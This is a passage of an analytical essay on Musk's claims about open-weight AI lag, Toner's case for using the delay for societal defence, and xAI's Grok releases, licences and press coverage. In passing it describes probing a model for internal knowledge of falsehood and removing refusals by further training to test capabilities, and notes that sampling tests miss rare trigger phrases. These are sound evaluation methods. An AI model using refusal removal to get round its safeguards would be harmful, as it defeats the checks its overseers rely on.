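She would rather use the time to make attacks less damaging. Her examples include helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, building the newest AI abilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and planning how to recover from a major attack. Against biological threats, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments and companies to prepare society for dangerous AI as well as trying to limit what models can do.

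Toner does support modest efforts to lengthen the time defenders have to prepare. She values the existing lag between closed and open models, and she wants better forecasts of dangerous abilities so that preparation can begin before a closed model has them. If forecasters predict an ability six months before a closed model has it, and open models follow five months later, defenders have eleven months, close to the top of Musk's range.

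However, much of her list takes longer than five months. Software companies can fix many flaws in that time, but developing new vaccines and rebuilding old infrastructure usually take years. Toner concedes that some windows may be too short, particularly if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive at once. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. She writes that societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than humans, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work there. If Musk feared loss of control from an open model at human level, her case for using the delay does not address that fear.

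## Musk's bias towards open source, and how the remark was quoted

Musk told Sunak that he leaned towards open source because "at least you can see what's going on". He almost immediately cast doubt on this, calling the weights a "gigantic file of inscrutable numbers". His doubt is fair but slightly overstated. People with the weights can learn a lot about how a model behaves and something about how it works. They usually can't learn why it turned out that way, because that depends on training data and code that developers, including Musk's own company, seldom publish.

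### What outsiders can learn from weights

Anyone can test a closed model without its weights by paying for access and asking it questions. Because the output is probabilistic, as Musk told Sunak, a tester has to ask many times and count the harmful answers. If there are none in n independent attempts, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. After a thousand harmless answers, that limit is about 0.3 per cent, but it applies only to questions like the ones the tester asked, so the test would miss a model that gives harmful answers only when a prompt contains some rare phrase.

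Testing is more dependable when the tester has the weights, because the developer can't change the model halfway through a study or block the tester's account. But running the model can take a lot of hardware. *Grok 2*, one of Musk's own models from xAI, is about 500 gigabytes and needs eight graphics processors with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each, according to its download page. A university laboratory can rent that hardware, but few people have it at home.

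Looking inside a model while it runs normally requires the weights. A model turns a question into an answer through many layers of arithmetic, and ordinary software can record the intermediate numbers at each layer. To test whether a model represents a statement as false even when its answer agrees with the statement, a researcher can record these numbers for a few thousand true and false statements, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on new statements, the numbers contain that information. To check whether the model uses it, the researcher alters the relevant numbers and sees whether the answer changes. Experiments like these can answer particular questions about a model, even though nobody can read its weights file from top to bottom like a program.

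Outsiders can also modify the model. The Grok 2 page lists seven versions that people have trained further and ten that they have compressed to use less memory. Testers can use further training to inspect a model, since training away its refusals lets them find out what it can do without them.

Outsiders cannot tell from the weights where a behaviour came from, though. If a chatbot favours one side of a political question, the cause might be the web pages it was trained on or a deliberate choice by the developer, and either could produce similar weights. Outsiders also cannot retrain the model with one thing changed to see what difference it makes. It is hard to tell, too, whether a benchmark's questions were in the training data.

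xAI has published very little that would help with this. When it released the weights of its first model, Grok-1, the programmer Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, noted that the company described the training data only as "a large amount of text data". For Grok 2, European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* (2026) lists no information about training data, no training code and no paper. The only documentation it found was instructions for use.

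A week after his talk with Sunak, Musk appeared on the computer scientist Lex Fridman's podcast, where he again compared a model to a giant file of comma-separated values and asked, "what is the source that is open?" He said that the code is very short and that most of the software work goes into curating the data, separating the good from the bad. If he is right, xAI has withheld the part that would tell outsiders the most.

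For Grok-1, xAI has published only the base model, which was trained to continue text but not further trained for conversation. For Grok 2, it has published only the finished model. Researchers often want both versions of a model because comparing them shows what the later training changed. The chatbot on X also drew on live data from the network, and Brady (2024), in *Musk's xAI open-sources Grok-1 Model*, reports that the Grok-1 release left out those connections. Someone studying the Grok-1 weights was therefore not studying exactly the system people used on X.

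### The delay Musk suggested to Fridman

Fridman asked about the pros and cons of open-sourcing AI to keep one company from getting too far ahead in artificial general intelligence. Musk began with computing power. Nobody could run such a system on a PC in a basement, "at least not yet", he said, and xAI had trained Grok on 8,000 of Nvidia's A100 processors. But training a model takes far more hardware than running it. By Willison's estimate, Grok-1 needs about 320 gigabytes of graphics memory to run, which four of the larger A100s would supply. The cost of training therefore limits who can build such a model much more than who can use one after its weights are published.

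When Fridman asked specifically about publishing models after training, Musk supported it, "perhaps with a slight time delay, I don't know, six months even", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He called himself "biased towards open sourcing", much as he had to Sunak. He gave no reason for the delay, which could protect a company's sales as well as give defenders time.

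The six-month release delay Musk suggested to Fridman is easy to confuse with the six months at the bottom of the range he gave Sunak. A developer chooses the release delay for its own model. The range he gave Sunak described a capability lag, which depends on how fast rival developers catch up and which no single company controls.

If a model is b months behind the frontier at launch and its developer publishes the weights d months later, the weights are b + d months behind when they come out. For example, xAI compared Grok-1 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had offered to developers in March 2023. If the two were about level, Grok-1 was roughly eight months behind when xAI announced it in November 2023. xAI published the weights four months later, when they were about a year behind.

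If every leading developer had adopted Musk's suggestion, each would have published its frontier models within six months of launch. Open models would never have lagged by more than six months, and the lag would have been shorter whenever another open developer caught up sooner. Defenders would have had at most six months to prepare for each new ability. Musk did not say whether he meant the delay to apply to everyone or only to xAI.

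Musk went straight on to say that he had set OpenAI in motion after Larry Page, then head of Google, dismissed his worries about AI safety at a time when Google employed perhaps two thirds of all AI researchers. He said he provided all the early funding, more than 40 million dollars, and that the "open" in the name stood for open source. He said OpenAI had since become "closed source for maximum profit", which he called "not good karma".

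In this complaint, Musk gives a different reason for openness from the one he gave Sunak. Publishing weights would stop a single company from controlling the technology, which would be worth something even if nobody could interpret the numbers, so his own doubt about inscrutable files weakens this argument less. The argument also suited him commercially, since xAI competes with OpenAI and would have gained from seeing its weights.

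### What xAI published, and when

xAI released Grok-1 on 17 March 2024. It had 314 billion weights, of which the model uses about a quarter for any given piece of text, according to xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024). The licence was Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and sell the material. Asif, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?*, called it the largest language model that anyone had yet made public, and set out to check whether it was also the best open one. Outsiders can do that sort of checking once the weights are out.

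xAI did not publish another model's weights for well over a year. When it unveiled Grok 3 in February 2025, the website Futurism called Musk's position hypocritical, because he attacked OpenAI for being closed while every Grok after the first was closed too. By the standard Musk had suggested to Fridman, the criticism was only partly fair at that point. Grok 3 was days old, and Grok 2, which xAI had launched in August 2024, had only just passed six months.

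xAI next released model weights in August 2025, when Musk announced that Grok 2.5, "our best model last year", was now open source. (xAI's download page calls it Grok 2.) Jiang, in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, pointed out that OpenAI had published two new open-weight models that same month. Musk had criticised OpenAI for being closed, but the models it gave away were newly released, unlike Grok 2.5.

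The licence was also much more restrictive than Grok-1's. Research and non-commercial use are free, and businesses must follow xAI's rules on acceptable use, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. The licence also prohibits using the model to train other large AI models. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* quotes an AI engineer who called it "custom with some anti-competitive terms".

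The licence, which xAI (2025) last updated that November, lets the company revoke the permission, although it could not retrieve copies that people already had. The drafting is not very careful, since one clause forbids using the model's output to train other general-purpose models, while a later one disclaims any restriction on what people do with output. Another clause directly affects transparency, because a licensee who sues anyone on the ground that the model infringes a copyright loses the licence and must delete every copy. A novelist who found passages from their own book in Grok 2's output would therefore have to stop examining the model if they sued for infringement.

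In the August 2025 post, Musk also promised to open Grok 3 "in about 6 months". Grok 3 was already six months old, so even a punctual release would have come a year after launch, twice the delay he had suggested to Fridman. In February 2026, when the release was due, someone on X asked whether xAI would make Grok 3 openly available and he answered "Yes", according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). But in July, It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source* (2026) reported that the six months had passed "with nothing to show for it". No release appears to have followed.

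| Model | Launch | Weights published | Release delay | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | About 4 months | Apache 2.0 |
| Grok 2.5 | 2024 | August 2025 | 8 to 12 months, depending on the version | xAI Community License |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Promised for about February 2026, still missing in July 2026 | At least 17 months | None yet |

Only Grok-1 came out within six months. The lengthening delays weaken the transparency argument, because outsiders can learn little from year-old weights about the model people are using now. Researchers can still practise their methods on old weights, though, and xAI gave outsiders more to examine by publishing Grok-1 and Grok 2.5 than OpenAI did with GPT-4, whose weights it never released.

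Musk's companies have been quicker to publish code. In January 2026 they released the code that ranks posts in X's "For You" feed, and on 15 July they released the source of a coding agent, Grok Build, under Apache 2.0. Yet the feed illustrates Musk's own doubt. He told Fridman that X ranked posts mostly by hand-written rules and that AI should do all the ranking. The 2026 version is built around a neural network based on Grok. Readers of the code can see how the parts fit together, but they can no longer find a rule that explains why one post ranked above another.

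### What Musk said about open models in 2026

In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and groups published a letter urging the American government not to crack down on open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. Constantin (2026) remarks in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that these developers of closed models would gain most from a crackdown. Musk wrote on X that he fully supported the letter, according to 杨's report *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

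The letter's signatories wrote that closed models are not safe merely because they are closed, since they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. This argument is close to what Musk told Sunak. Musk's support for the letter did not commit xAI to releasing anything, and he can consistently defend other companies' freedom to publish weights while withholding his own.

In November 2026 someone challenged Musk on X about the Chinese models available in Cursor, a coding tool that belongs to SpaceX. He replied that his companies do not offer open-source models. *« Nous ne proposons pas de modèles open source »* (2026), from the French site Goodtech, reports this reply and calls it a play on words based on the difference between open source and open weights. He had a point in the strict sense of "open source", since the Chinese models are open-weight and Grok 2 also fell short of that standard.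 But he had used the term loosely with Sunak, and fifteen months before the Cursor exchange he had called Grok 2.5 open source himself.

### How the press quoted the remark

Reporters who covered the London conversation mostly wrote about jobs and killer robots. The few who mentioned open source each reported a different part of Musk's answer.

IoT World Today gave the most complete version of the remark. It includes the six-to-twelve-month lag, the "okay situation", Musk's slight bias towards open source and his doubt about whether anyone can see what is going on. It leaves out his worry about open-source AI reaching human-level intelligence, which makes him sound more relaxed about open models than he was.

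The trade publication Data Center Dynamics shortened the answer and changed its meaning. It reported that open-source AI "will always be a year behind" closed algorithms and will therefore be five times worse. Musk described a tendency to lag by six to twelve months, which the paraphrase turned into a permanent rule. A single open model that lagged by only eleven months would refute the paraphrase but not Musk's claim. The article preserves the wording of his joke about comma-separated values, that "our digital God is a CSV file".

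*Sunak's toadying interview with Elon Musk*, a column in The New European, ignored the lag and discussed the black-box problem, which the columnist thought might keep open models from bringing the benefits people hope for. The columnist had made the same point in a paper for the think tank Demos before the summit, and attributed it to many people concerned with AI safety. As the columnist noted, Musk was repeating a familiar argument. The column applies the argument to openness in general, but it is strongest against the idea that publishing a model's weights explains how the model works. It is weaker against the case for openness based on probing and modifying models, which people can do without reading the weights file.

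The podcast episode on Metacast leaves Musk's words unchanged but is billed as the "latest interview of Elon Musk", and its description does not mention 2023 or Sunak. A listener could easily take six to twelve months as Musk's estimate for 2026, when Epoch AI's general index put the lag at about four months. The recording does contain clues to its age, since the most recent model Musk mentions is GPT-4 and his host says the summit has just taken place.

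Estimates of the lag now mostly circulate without Musk's name. Epoch AI, AISI and the others who measured it used test scores, so their figures do not depend on his. There is no sign that the remark shaped the public argument between the investors Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen over open models in March 2024, or any submission to a government. Musk's dispute with OpenAI reached the courts, and Futurism counted four legal filings in 2024 alone. In those filings, Musk accuses the company of abandoning its open-source roots and effectively becoming a Microsoft subsidiary. His complaint does not depend on how many months open models are behind.
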